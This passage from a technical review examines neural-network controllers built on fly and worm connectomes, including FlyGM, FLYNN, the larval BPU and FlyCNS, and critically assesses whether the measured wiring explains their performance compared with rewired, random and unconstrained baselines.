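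It is still reasonable to study how FlyGM produces the commands it copies from its expert, since it must do so through connections that the expert lacks. Studying the expert would help little, because the two networks share no units.

### Walking and turning

FlyGM starts from rest with irregular steps and settles into a coordinated gait after about 80 milliseconds, or about 40 commands at flybody's walking rate of one every 2 milliseconds. It then walks steadily at 3 cm per second, about ten body lengths per second. The front and hind legs on the left move together with the middle leg on the right, and these three take turns with the other three. Insects commonly use this alternating tripod gait, which keeps three feet on the ground at a time.

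In numerical tests, FlyGM's heading was off by 5.57 degrees on average when the fly walked straight at this speed, and the error grew with sharper turns. Jin and colleagues also demonstrate a left turn at 10 radians per second while the fly walks at 3 cm per second. At those speeds, the fly completes a circle with a radius of 3 millimetres, about its own body length, in just over 0.6 seconds. FlyGM makes the turn by taking shorter strides on the inside and longer ones on the outside.

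Jin and colleagues write that this asymmetry arose naturally from the network's dynamics, without extra control rules. But the network could have learned it from the expert, which already turned in the same way, as real flies do, and whose training videos included turns. The network could also have learned the tripod gait from the expert, which would be expected to use it after being trained to match real leg movements. Both behaviours show that a network with fly wiring can learn a fly's gait, but not that the wiring produces the gait.

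A flaw in the expert could help test how much FlyGM copied from it. Vaxenburg and colleagues found that their controller changes the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies don't do. If FlyGM has the same bias, it probably came from the demonstrations, but an investigator who didn't know about the expert might look for the cause in small differences between the left and right halves of the connectome. Jin and colleagues illustrate only a left turn, so their published example can't show whether FlyGM has the bias.

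### Flight

For flight, Jin and colleagues trained the same graph again with a different encoder and decoder. This policy receives 104 observations and no images, and it returns 12 commands. It has the same connections as the walking policy but its own trained parameters, so a neuron's role in one policy may differ from its role in the other.

The flight policy modifies a wing beat that flybody supplies. flybody's pattern generator stores a cycle of wing angles based on recordings of a hovering fruit fly, repeats it about 218 times per second, and converts it into torques. The policy adds corrections to those torques, adjusts the beat frequency within a narrow range, and moves the head and abdomen. In flybody's standard set-up, the policy can issue about 23 commands during each beat.

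These corrections are needed because the stored cycle ignores how the body is moving and cannot keep the simulated fly hovering by itself. With the trained policy, the fly held a straight course at 20 cm per second and stayed pointed in the right direction. Jin and colleagues give no error figures for flight comparable to those for walking. Their result is evidence that the graph can stabilise a flying body, but the wing-beat rhythm comes from outside the graph, so it would be a mistake to search the flight policy for the neurons that generate it.

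Flight was added after the 2025 workshop version, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, which called the model flyGNN. The workshop abstract reports gait initiation, straight walking and turning, but mentions neither flight nor a comparison with other wirings.

### What the synapse counts and descriptors contribute

Jin and colleagues tested two parts of FlyGM by removing or simplifying them and repeating both stages of training. They trained FlyGM with and without the synapse counts and signs, and in each case either kept the descriptors, removed them, or made all neurons of a broad class, such as optic or descending neurons, share one. The table gives the average heading error in degrees:

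| Descriptors | Counts and signs | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s, 3 cm/s | Turning at 7 rad/s, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | Kept | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| One per neuron | Removed | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| One per broad class | Kept | 4.25 | 5.59 | 6.01 | 9.10 |
| One per broad class | Removed | 4.75 | 6.61 | 8.65 | 13.43 |
| None | Kept | 5.26 | 6.02 | 7.03 | 9.17 |
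| None | Removed | 5.00 | 6.59 | 8.52 | 13.23 |

The descriptors contribute little when the counts and signs are present. Each of the roughly 139,000 neurons has 32 descriptor numbers, or about 4.5 million in all, and removing all of them adds less than a degree of error in each test. Sharing them within classes even improves two of the four results. Jin and colleagues list nine classes for their activity plots. If the sharing used the same list, the network performed nearly as well with about 300 numbers as with 4.5 million.

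In the sharpest turn, removing the counts and signs adds about 4 degrees of error when neurons lack their own descriptors and 2.7 degrees when they have them. The descriptors can apparently make up for some of the missing information. This is a reason to interpret them cautiously, since nothing in training ties them to excitability or any other property of the real neuron. They can just as well compensate for a wrong sign or a quirk of the simulated body.

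For interpretation, the version with counts and signs but no descriptors looks like the better one to study. All its neurons apply the same function, so any difference in how two of them respond must come from their connections or from the signals that reach them. In the full model, the difference could also come from 32 trained numbers with no known biological meaning. Removing those numbers seems worth the loss of less than one degree of accuracy.

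Even this simplest version keeps the trained encoder, gate, shared network and decoder. The ablations therefore don't show how much of the walking the decoder could produce from the output of an arbitrary graph. Testing that requires the comparison with rewired and random graphs.

### The computing cost

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FlyGM takes longer per step and needs more memory than an ordinary multilayer network. They trained it on graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the graph contains only the 2.7 million connections of at least five synapses, a rough estimate from the published sizes is that four passes over 32 channels take about 350 million multiplications, not counting the shared network. The walking expert needs about one million for its whole calculation.

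A robot would have to do this much computation at every step. The computation also makes the network harder to interpret, because checking an explanation across an ensemble requires training the network many times. Flyvis, a much smaller network, has an ensemble of 50 models. Matching that with FlyGM would require 50 rounds of imitation learning and PPO on a graph of the whole brain.

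## Connectome policies for navigation, robots and chess

FlyGM uses a fly's wiring to move a simulated fly. Other groups have modeled networks on animal nervous systems for tasks the animals never do, such as parking a rover, steering a car, navigating around obstacles or choosing chess moves. These systems vary widely in how much measured wiring they contain, and some contain almost none.

### Worm circuits and worm-like circuits

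The older controllers come from the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) used the tap-withdrawal circuit, which makes the worm move forwards or backwards when something taps its dish. This version of the circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses, and it keeps the measured connections and the type of each one (excitatory, inhibitory or electrical). Training set the strength of each connection and some electrical properties of each neuron. Training can in effect delete a connection by reducing its strength to zero, but it can't add one.

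The training method was a simple random search, which changes the parameters slightly at random, runs the simulated robot several times, and keeps the change if the score improves. The circuit learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, drive an underpowered car up a hill, make a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, and park a rover in simulation. It then parked a real rover. The half-cheetah has 17 sensor readings and six motors, too many for four sensory neurons and two motor neurons, so the team added trained linear layers on both sides of the circuit.

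Unusually for this field, Hasani and colleagues also trained ten random circuits with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. The worm circuit's average score was 866 against the random circuits' 138 on the pendulum, 91.5 against 54 on the hill, and 2,891 against 1,743 for the half-cheetah. But the only constraint on the random circuits was that nothing could connect to a sensory neuron, so some may have had no useful route from a sensor to the right motor neuron. The result is good evidence that the worm's circuit is better than a random one, but not that it is better than another sensible layout of the same size.

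The team also compared the circuit with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent network whose gates control what it stores, with the same number of cells. The worm circuit solved the pendulum task in 90% of runs, compared with 40% for the LSTM, but it solved the hill task in only 80%, compared with 100% for the LSTM. An ordinary multilayer network solved both tasks in every run.

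Hasani and colleagues interpreted the parking circuit by comparing each neuron's activity with that of a motor neuron and counting how often the two changed in the same direction. The neurons AVA, AVD and AVM mostly rose and fell with the motor neuron that turns the rover right, while PVD, PLM and PVC mostly changed in the opposite direction. These are only correlations, since the team did not test whether silencing AVA stopped the rover from turning right. The labels are also ambiguous. Under the published rule, a contribution counts as positive if the changes in the same direction number more than half of those in the opposite direction, and negative in the reverse case, so a neuron with a 60:40 split meets both definitions.

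The worm neurons' names don't help much here either. AVA drives backward crawling in the worm, but in the rover it is active during right turns because the team attached the motor neuron for right turns to it.

The better-known driving network, described in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), contains no measured circuit, and none of its 19 control neurons has a counterpart in the worm. Its "neural circuit policies" share the abbreviation NCP with the "neuronal circuit policies" of 2018. A convolutional network (a standard type of image-processing network) reduces the camera image to 32 features, and the 19 control neurons, with 253 synapses, convert these into a steering command. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) explains that the layout follows the worm's general pattern, in which connections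 are sparse, sensory neurons feed interneurons, interneurons and command neurons form loops, and command neurons feed motor neurons.

According to Synced (2020), the driving network's errors were comparable to an LSTM's, although its control network was 970 times sparser. Lechner and colleagues found that the LSTM did best in the passive test but did not drive properly when they disturbed its input. Chahine et al. (2023) later tested related networks on drones that fly towards a target.

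Hasani also claimed, in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), that one can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. Part of the published comparison plots each cell's activity against the steering output for 13 cells of the driving network and 64 of an LSTM, and 13 cells are easier to inspect than 64 regardless of how they are wired.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, made a fairer comparison by using networks with similar numbers of cells. For each cell, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the state of the robot, such as the angle of a joint. Each path through the tree is a rule for when the cell is active. A cell is easier to interpret if it needs few rules and no other cell matches the same ones. They measure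 the second property with the mutual information gap, which is larger when one cell matches a rule much better than the next-best cell does. The table also includes the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

| Network | Rules per cell, half-cheetah | Gap, half-cheetah | Rules per cell, driving | Gap, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP (2020 design) | 3.94 | 0.216 | 4.12 | 0.390 |
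| LSTM | 5.62 | 0.145 | 4.25 | 0.195 |
| GRU | 5.78 | 0.183 | 3.88 | 0.161 |

The NCP has the largest gap in both tasks. It needs clearly fewer rules than the others for the half-cheetah, but about as many for driving. However, Wang and colleagues examined only the command neurons of the NCP but the whole recurrent state of the LSTM and GRU, so part of the difference may come from choosing a convenient layer. The rules also describe when a cell is active, not how it affects the robot's movement. Even at face value, the result supports small, sparse, layered networks rather than measured wiring, which this NCP does not have.

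### FLYNN: navigating with failed sensors

In *FLYNN*, Wang and Chen (2026) used the measured wiring of a whole fly brain to steer a simulated robot. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026), which extended the network a few months later, gives the network's update equation. It has the same form as the KAIST network's, with a bias added to each neuron's input. The FlyWire map determines which 3.7 million weights can differ from zero. Training sets those weights, the biases of 138,584 neurons, and a leak rate for each class of neuron, which controls how fast old activity fades. The paper describes no rule that keeps a weight close to its synapse count or preserves its sign, so FLYNN, like the KAIST network, may use an inhibitory neuron to excite its targets.

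The robot has to reach a random goal in an arena 14 metres square with 20 obstacles. Each attempt lasts at most 12 seconds and succeeds if the robot ends within 0.8 metres of the goal. The robot receives images from two cameras, signals from touch sensors and the direction of the goal. A small trained network converts the activity of the descending neurons, which in a fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, into a speed and a heading.

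FLYNN learns by a form of imitation called DAgger. In ordinary imitation, the policy sees only situations that the expert got into, so it may not know what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger lets the policy drive, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation that arose, and adds the answers to the training data. The expert here is a conventional path planner. For a speed v and heading θ from the expert, and v̂ and θ̂ from the network, the error is

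( v̂ − v )² + 2 · [ 1 − cos( θ̂ − θ ) ]

so a heading that is off by 90 degrees costs 2 and one in the opposite direction costs 4.

Wang and Chen found that FLYNN navigated about as well as hand-crafted networks of similar size, and performed better with unfamiliar images and missing sensors. When all vision failed, it kept working while the hand-crafted networks largely failed, even those trained with camera failures. Wang and Chen suggest that FLYNN's modular internal activity might be the reason. Even without vision, however, the robot can still sense the direction of the goal and detect collisions.

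### Adding LiDAR

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi gave the robot a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser light along 32 rays spread across 270 degrees in front of the robot. Each reading enters the network as 1 − r/8, where r is the distance in metres up to 8, so an obstacle 2 metres away gives 0.75. A mapping passes these values to 37 neurons that, in the fly, sense vibrations of bristles on the head. Training adjusts only the mapping's overall gain.

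They compared the result with three other networks that received the same scan. EfficientNet and MobileNet are convolutional image networks, here with a GRU added for memory. The third, SmallWorld, is a recurrent network on an artificial graph, in which most connections are local and some are long-range shortcuts. They also retrained the original FLYNN without LiDAR. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, first with the scan on and then with it off, over 500 arenas:

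| Condition | FLYNN-LiDAR | FLYNN, retrained without LiDAR | EfficientNet | MobileNet | SmallWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vision | 96.6 / 83.8 | 95.2 | 85.2 / 84.2 | 86.6 / 83.8 | 88.8 / 71.4 |
| Left eye off | 73.4 / 55.0 | 83.4 | 59.2 / 55.2 | 85.4 / 74.8 | 71.0 / 37.4 |
| Right eye off | 91.6 / 74.4 | 81.0 | 66.0 / 57.6 | 62.6 / 55.4 | 62.4 / 59.8 |
| No vision | 64.6 / 45.2 | 53.4 | 44.6 / 36.0 | 56.6 / 41.2 | 53.0 / 36.2 |
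| New textures | 58.4 / 44.2 | 29.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7.4 / 26.8 |

Leaving aside the new textures, there are 24 comparisons between FLYNN-LiDAR and the three networks that also have a scanner. FLYNN-LiDAR did better in 17 and worse in two, and the other five showed no statistically significant difference. Both losses were to MobileNet when the left eye was off, by 12 points with the scan on and almost 20 with it off.

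With no vision, turning on the scan raises FLYNN-LiDAR's success rate from 45.2% to 64.6%. This overstates the benefit of LiDAR, because the lower figure comes from a network that was trained with the scan always on and then lost it. FLYNN retrained without LiDAR reaches 53.4%, and compared with that network, LiDAR adds about 11 points instead of 19. With full vision, the 1.4-point difference between the two networks is not significant. With one eye off, the LiDAR version does 10 points worse or 10.6 points better depending on the eye, and both networks succeed about 82% of the time when averaged over the two eyes.

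Without vision, FLYNN-LiDAR also collides often, averaging 40 collisions per attempt with the scan on and 80 with it off. An attempt still counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal despite collisions. The scan is more useful when vision is intermittent. With both cameras off for half of each four-second cycle, FLYNN-LiDAR succeeds in 89.6% of attempts, compared with 73.6% for the best of the other three networks.

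The row for new textures covers tests in which realistic surfaces replace the checkerboard of the training arena. Both convolutional networks fail every time, although they reach the goal in around half of attempts with the scan on and no vision, so the unfamiliar images apparently mislead them. FLYNN-LiDAR with the scan off does about as well with new textures (44.2%) as with no vision (45.2%), so it may be robust because it largely ignores images it can't use. The original wiring doesn't guarantee this, since the retrained FLYNN falls from 53.4% without vision to 29.2% with new textures.

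Comparing FLYNN-LiDAR with EfficientNet and MobileNet can't show how much of its advantage comes from the fly's wiring, because they differ from it in nearly every respect. SmallWorld is a closer comparison. It has almost the same number of neurons, and FLYNN-LiDAR beats it by 7.8 points with full vision and 11.6 with none when the scan is on. However, SmallWorld has about 45% more recurrent weights, a total that seems to match the number of entries in the FlyWire table before the team merged entries for the same connection. It also doesn't preserve each fly neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

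A bigger problem is that Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once. Their significance tests account for random variation between arenas but not between training runs. The original FLYNN had a success rate of about 44.3% without vision and 42.1% with new textures, while their retrained version reached 53.4% and 29.2%. Differences in the amount of training and the test conditions may explain part of this gap, but two networks with the same design can clearly differ by as much as FLYNN-LiDAR and SmallWorld do.

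FLYNN-LiDAR does much better with the right eye off than with the left off, whereas the retrained FLYNN does about equally well in both cases. Both networks have the same fly wiring, so the wiring alone doesn't explain the asymmetry. Someone studying only FLYNN-LiDAR might attribute it to the connectome, which has slightly fewer visual columns' worth of neurons on the left. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi point out that this imbalance should favor the right eye, whereas the network does best when it has to rely on the left.

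Nobody has yet published an ensemble of these networks, but training more copies should be feasible. FLYNN-LiDAR performs about 3.9 million multiplications per control step, a third as many as MobileNet and roughly a hundredth of the estimate for FlyGM given earlier. The count is low because each neuron's state is one number and activity crosses one connection per step.

### The larval connectome as an image classifier and chess player

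The Biological Processing Unit (BPU) of Yu and colleagues, the fixed reservoir described earlier, makes fuller use of measured wiring. Training changed only its input and output mappings, yet it correctly classified 98% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 58% of the images in CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

The baseline, a feedforward network with the same number of trained parameters and a fixed random layer in the middle, scored 97% and 52%. This is a sensible comparison for showing that the BPU works, but it isn't a rewired control. Unlike the baseline, the BPU is recurrent and sparse and processes each image over several steps, and any of these differences could explain its six-point lead on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues did not shuffle the larva's connections and repeat the test. They could have run a similar test by using their method for enlarging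 the connectome to build a network of the original size entirely from randomly generated neurons, which would have shown whether the individual connections matter.

Much of the learning also happens before the signal reaches the connectome. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a full linear mapping to the 430 sensory neurons has about 1.3 million trained weights, compared with 65,000 fixed weights in the connectome. When the team sent images to one type of sensory neuron at a time, 26 neurons associated with breathing did better than 29 associated with sight, at least with few training images. A neuron's label is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is to the classifier.

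For chess, Yu and colleagues put a trained encoder in front of the fixed network to condense the board to 256 numbers. The system learns to match the chess program Stockfish's estimates of a position's winning chances. They test it on 10,000 puzzles and count a puzzle as solved only if every move is correct.

After training on 10,000 games, the smaller version solved about 59% of the puzzles. The team describes this as nearly ten times better than any size of Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But the encoder has a large advantage because it receives the position as a graph of all possible moves, with labels for legal moves, captures and defended pieces. A Transformer that reads the position as text has to learn these relations from examples.

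The headline figure of 91.7% comes from a larger version with about two million parameters. It uses minimax search, which looks six moves ahead and assumes that both players choose the best available move. The nine-million-parameter Transformer it beat did not use search. The larger version also beat a Transformer of its own size without search, but the two designs are very different, since the larger version puts a convolutional encoder in front of a connectome. Yu and colleagues report no test in which the same encoder feeds a rewired network, a random one or none at all. Without such a test, the chess results are not evidence that the larva's wiring contributes anything.

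### FlyCNS: one ratio from the connectome

*FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) uses a single ratio from the fly to control a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Each leg has its own controller for three joints, and a central coordinator handles the whole body. At each step, each leg can send one message up to the coordinator and receive one back down. A message has 1,028 bits, so sending all eight at every step takes 8,224 bits. The robot has to walk well while its controllers send far fewer. When a message doesn't arrive, the receiver uses the last one it got.

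The ratio comes from BANC, the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Zhang and colleagues made one table of connections from three groups of leg sensory neurons to 16 groups of ascending neurons, and another from 16 groups of descending neurons to three groups of leg motor neurons. They then calculated the effective rank of each table. A matrix can be broken down into independent patterns of connection, whose strengths are its singular values. If q_j is pattern j's share of the total strength, the effective rank is

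r = exp( − Σ_j q_j · log q_j )

With three groups on one side, the effective rank r ranges from 1, when one pattern accounts for everything, to 3, when all three patterns are equally strong. The ascending table contributes 0.554 of the sum of the two ranks and the descending table 0.446. FlyCNS uses these shares as the target for dividing messages between the two directions. That is a large assumption, because effective rank measures how varied the connections are, not how much traffic they carry.

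During reinforcement learning, FlyCNS pays a small penalty when its division of messages, ρ, departs from the biological one, p:

0.01 · D( ρ , p )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for FlyGM's imitation stage. An even split between the two directions costs only about 0.00006.

FlyCNS follows movement commands well even when communication is limited. At the tightest budget, about a quarter of full communication, it scored 0.882, against 0.934 with all messages. A baseline that also learns when to send messages scored 0.436, and one that sends them on a fixed schedule scored 0.547. The differences were smaller on a second set of commands, where FlyCNS scored 0.882, the learned baseline 0.767 and the fixed-schedule baseline 0.840. FlyCNS also used fewer bits than either baseline. The results varied little over three training runs, so the advantage is probably real.

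There is no good reason to credit the ratio for it. Zhang and colleagues report no run in which they removed the penalty, set the target to an even split or swapped the two numbers. They also trained FlyCNS on a schedule that starts with full communication and gradually reduces it, and they describe no such schedule for the baselines. The schedule could easily make a large difference, since a robot that learns to walk with full communication before reducing it has an easier task than one that must learn to walk and to communicate less at the same time.

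The communication within the trained robots is evidence against the importance of the fly's ratio. In the FlyCNS robots, only 42–47% of it goes up from the legs, short of the 55% target. The learned baseline has no biological target, yet its share is almost exactly half, which is closer to the fly's ratio. The penalty seems to have been too weak to produce the intended division. A convincing test of the ratio would keep the training schedule and change only the target.

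### How much measured wiring survives

The table orders the systems by the kind of wiring information that remains after training, with FlyGM for comparison:

| System | What survives from the map | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| BPU | Every connection, with its sign and synapse count | Input and output mappings, and an encoder for chess |
| FlyGM | Every connection, with its sign and synapse count | Neuron descriptors, a shared network, and the input and output networks |
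| Tap-withdrawal circuit (2018) | Which neurons connect, and the type of each connection | Connection strengths and neuron properties |
| FLYNN and FLYNN-LiDAR | Which neurons connect | Every weight, biases, leak rates and the readout |
| FlyCNS | At most one ratio, which the robot's traffic does not match | The whole controller |
| Driving network (2020) | Nothing measured, only the worm's general layout | The whole controller |

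The BPU comes before FlyGM because all of the BPU's neurons follow the same fixed rule, whereas FlyGM's descriptors let training change how each neuron responds. The tap-withdrawal circuit has only 28 synapses but keeps more information about each one than FLYNN does about its 3.7 million.

Researchers can look up individual units of the first four systems in a map of the animal. Only the first three also constrain whether a connection excites or inhibits, so predictions about the effect of silencing a named neuron have less anatomical support in FLYNN. FlyCNS and the 2020 driving network have no units that correspond to particular neurons, so explaining them has to start from the trained network, as with any other policy.

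## Comparisons with rewired, random and unconstrained networks

If a network with a fly's wiring produces good walking, the cause may be the exact pattern of connections, something coarser such as their sparsity, or the trained parts around them. Researchers try to separate these possibilities by training control networks on the same task. Each control keeps some properties of the connectome and removes others, so what we can infer when the connectome network outperforms a control depends on which properties that control kept.

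### What each control removes

The simplest graph control is an Erdős–Rényi graph, which has as many neurons and connections as the connectome but places the connections at random. The number of connections per neuron varies much less in such a graph than in the connectome. The KAIST network of Cho and colleagues has about 153 inputs per neuron on average, and in a random graph of that density nearly every neuron would have between 115 and 190. A brain has hubs with far more partners, so a connectome may outperform an Erdős–Rényi graph only because it has hubs.

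A degree-preserving rewiring rules that out, because it keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and changes only which neurons they join. The researcher picks two connections, a → b and c → d, and exchanges their targets to get a → d and c → b. Suppose A and B connect to each other, and so do C and D:

Before: A → B, B → A, C → D, D → C

After one swap: A → D, B → A, C → B, D → C

Every neuron still has one input and one output, but the two mutual pairs have become a single loop, A → D → C → B → A. Millions of such swaps break up mutual pairs and clusters and reroute the paths between distant regions. If the connectome still outperforms the rewired network, one of the properties that the swaps changed is probably the reason.

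Some circuits cannot be rewired by swapping connections. In the four-neuron touch circuit used earlier, L and R each connect to I and O, and I connects to O. Every possible swap would duplicate a connection, connect a neuron to itself or change nothing. The degrees already determine the whole circuit, so this control cannot show that the circuit's wiring matters.

A dense recurrent network replaces the connectome's graph with connections between all units. With the same number of trained weights, it has far fewer units (5,058 instead of 166,700 in the KAIST study), so if it performs worse, the cause could be either its density or its small size. A multilayer network has neither a graph nor a memory, so outperforming it is the weakest evidence about wiring.

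### FlyGM and its baselines

Jin and colleagues put three controls through the same imitation and reinforcement learning as FlyGM. The table gives the average heading error in degrees and includes two of the simplified FlyGM versions described earlier:

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s, 3 cm/s | Turning at 7 rad/s, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
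| FlyGM, unit weights | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| FlyGM, unit weights, one descriptor per broad class | 4.75 | 6.61 | 8.65 | 13.43 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Multilayer network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Erdős–Rényi graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |

FlyGM has the lowest error of the four main networks in every condition. But its connections were weighted by signed synapse counts, while every connection in the rewired and random graphs had a weight of 1. A fairer comparison uses FlyGM with unit weights. Its error on the sharpest turn is then 11.00 degrees, and its lead over the rewired graph falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6. About half of the apparent benefit of the wiring pattern therefore comes from the counts and signs.

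The same correction also changes Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the connectome's structural advantage grows as the task gets harder. When the connectome and the rewired graph both have unit weights, the connectome leads by 2.9 degrees in the slow straight walk, 1.9 in the faster one, 2.8 in the gentler turn and 2.6 in the sharper one. This lead is larger than the spread between repeated measurements, but it doesn't grow with difficulty. Only the version with counts and signs has a larger lead in sharp turns.

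With unit weights and shared descriptors, FlyGM does about as well as the rewired graph in the sharpest turn, at 13.43 degrees against 13.55. The comparison probably puts FlyGM at a disadvantage, since the rewired graph seems to have kept a trained descriptor for each neuron. Even so, FlyGM does better by 1.1 to 3.1 degrees in the other three conditions. In the sharpest turn, giving every neuron its own descriptor helps about as much as using the fly's connections instead of rewired ones.

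Jin and colleagues defend the unit weights by arguing that the descriptors can capture structural properties without the synapse counts and signs. Their own ablation gives reason to doubt this, since the counts and signs improve FlyGM's sharpest turn even when the descriptors are present. The missing control is a rewired graph that assigns the signed counts to the new connections. They also don't report the number of swaps, which matters a good deal, as a study of flyvis discussed below illustrates.

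The random graph's error of 125 degrees may reflect the simulated fly falling over rather than steering badly. Jin and colleagues also trained a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses, and its fly fell over at the start of every sharp turn. Its error in that condition was 125.73 degrees. The random graph's nearly identical error suggests that its fly usually fell too. If so, the policy failed completely, and its error can't be compared with the others as a measure of how accurately it turned.

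The multilayer network is also a weaker baseline than it sounds. Jin and colleagues state that it has more parameters than FlyGM, but by their description of the layers it has roughly 0.9 million, while FlyGM's descriptors alone come to about 4.5 million. It also first compresses the 1,253 observations into 32 numbers. FlyGM's encoder does the same, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the expert that both networks copied is itself a multilayer network without such a bottleneck. Jin and colleagues don't report the expert's heading error. Without it, the result shows only that this small network steers worse than the connectome, not that ordinary networks do in general.

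Finally, Jin and colleagues compared FlyGM with five standard graph neural networks, which also pass signals along the connections of a graph. The best earned an average reward of 145, against 334 for FlyGM. They attribute the gap to the fly's wiring and the signs of its connections. However, they say these networks used the same division of FlyWire's neurons into afferent, intrinsic and efferent, which suggests that the networks ran on the fly's graph too. If so, the wiring can't explain the gap. Memory limits also restricted the other networks to between 4 and 16 numbers per neuron, compared with FlyGM's 32.

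### A study in which the advantage disappeared

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) started from a result that favoured the connectome and made the comparison stricter one step at a time. It used flyvis, the vision model described earlier, which is not a policy. The network's task was to output the direction of a moving edge, θ, as the pair (cos θ, sin θ).

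In the first comparison, both the fly's graph and a random graph started with parameters that earlier training had fitted to the fly's graph. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 for the fly's graph and 0.698 for the random graph. When Dhiman started both from the same random parameters instead, the random graph's loss was 0.002 lower. The random graph still had slightly higher average activity, which could suggest lower efficiency, but that difference disappeared when Dhiman replaced it with a degree-preserving rewiring of the fly's graph. Across five rewired graphs and three random starts, the average loss was 0.5155 for the fly's wiring and 0.5172 for the rewired versions.

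The first step of this argument is convincing. Parameters fitted to one graph are a poor starting point for training another, so anyone who trains a connectome network from a published checkpoint should also train the controls from scratch. The comparison is also fairer than FlyGM's in one respect, because each connection keeps its parameters when a swap changes its target.

The second step is much weaker, because the rewired graphs are still mostly the fly's. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a graph of 1,513,231 connections, of which 12,380 connect a neuron to itself and stayed fixed. That leaves 1,500,851 connections to choose from. It is about 0.17 swaps per connection, and each swap changes two connections, so the average number of changes per connection is

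2 × 250,000 / 1,500,851 ≈ 0.333

If the swaps fall at random, the share of connections that none of them touches is

exp( −0.333 ) ≈ 0.72

So about 72% of the connections stay in place, and the control might keep most of any advantage the fly's wiring has.

Training also lasted only five or ten steps. The six test directions are evenly spaced, so a decoder that ignores the stimulus does best by always outputting (0, 0), which gives a squared error of cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, or 0.5 per coordinate. If the reported loss is an average over the two coordinates, as in standard software, all the freshly initialized networks were still at about that level. Networks that have learned nothing will score the same whatever their wiring. Dhiman limits the claim to early learning, and the study can't show whether a difference would have appeared later.

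### A study in which it survived

Cho and colleagues rewired the male fly's connectome far more thoroughly. They made five swaps per connection, which should leave almost none untouched, but about 0.59% of the original connections remained because some swaps recreate an old connection by chance. They trained both the fly's graph and the rewired graphs from random weights, on two tasks that flies don't have to solve.

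The first task was adding two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. Training used 3,584 sums and the test used 792 others, with reversed pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 always kept in the same set. The fly's graph averaged 92.77% over four training runs, and three rewired graphs averaged 67.93% over eight runs in total. The lowest run on the fly's graph reached 78.79%, which was still above the best rewired run at 72.47%.

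The second task is a small language test. Sensory neurons from the fly's legs receive two events in sequence, such as strong pressure on one leg and then weak movement on another. The network then receives a question about these events and assigns a probability to each of two descriptions, which differ in the order of the events. Cho and colleagues repeat this with the events reversed, which gives four scores. The network passes only if both correct pairings of events and description score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orders of the scores meet this condition, so guessing would succeed about 16.67% of the time.

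The fly's graph passed 61.59% of these tests and the rewired graphs 44.17%, averaged over four ways of choosing the neurons that receive words and produce answers. The fly's graph beat all four rewired graphs under every choice. Its lead was largest, at 26 points, under the first choice, which the team had used to develop the method. The average lead under the other three was about 14 points, which is probably a better estimate of its advantage.

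Using the first choice of neurons, the team also trained 20 rewired graphs once each. The best scored 58.85%, against 71.35% for the fly's graph. Some of the variation among the 20 must come from chance in training, because three runs on one rewired graph scored 38%, 56% and 46%. The fly's graph varied less between runs with this choice of neurons, and the worst of its three runs, at 68.23%, beat all 20 rewired graphs.

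This is the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring contains something useful beyond the number of connections each neuron has. Training changes only the weights between neurons, so the result can't come from a trained encoder or decoder. Still, both tasks are artificial, neither involves controlling a body, and the wiring comes from one fly.

Cho and colleagues also trained the dense recurrent network, but only on the language task. It averaged 8.72% over four runs, which is below chance. A network can score this low because it never passes if it picks the same description whatever the events. The rewired graphs did far better, so most of the 53-point gap between the dense network and the fly's graph doesn't come from the fly's particular wiring pattern. Sparsity, the much larger number of units or the degrees could explain it. The dense network also used the learning rate and other settings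 chosen for the connectome models, so it might do much better if tuned separately.

The two studies look contradictory until one compares what they did:

| | Dhiman | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | flyvis, 45,669 neurons | Male fly, 166,700 neurons |
| Trained parameters in the fly part | 734, shared across connections | 25.6 million, one per connection |
| Swaps per connection | 0.17 | 5 |
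| Original connections left | About 72% | About 0.59% |
| Length of training | 5 or 10 steps | Up to 100 passes through the sums; four million words and symbols |
| Fly's wiring against rewired | No difference | Ahead by 25 points on addition and 17 on language |

The two results differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Repeating the flyvis comparison with five swaps per connection and training to the end would be more informative than further argument about the existing results.

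### Is reciprocity the reason?

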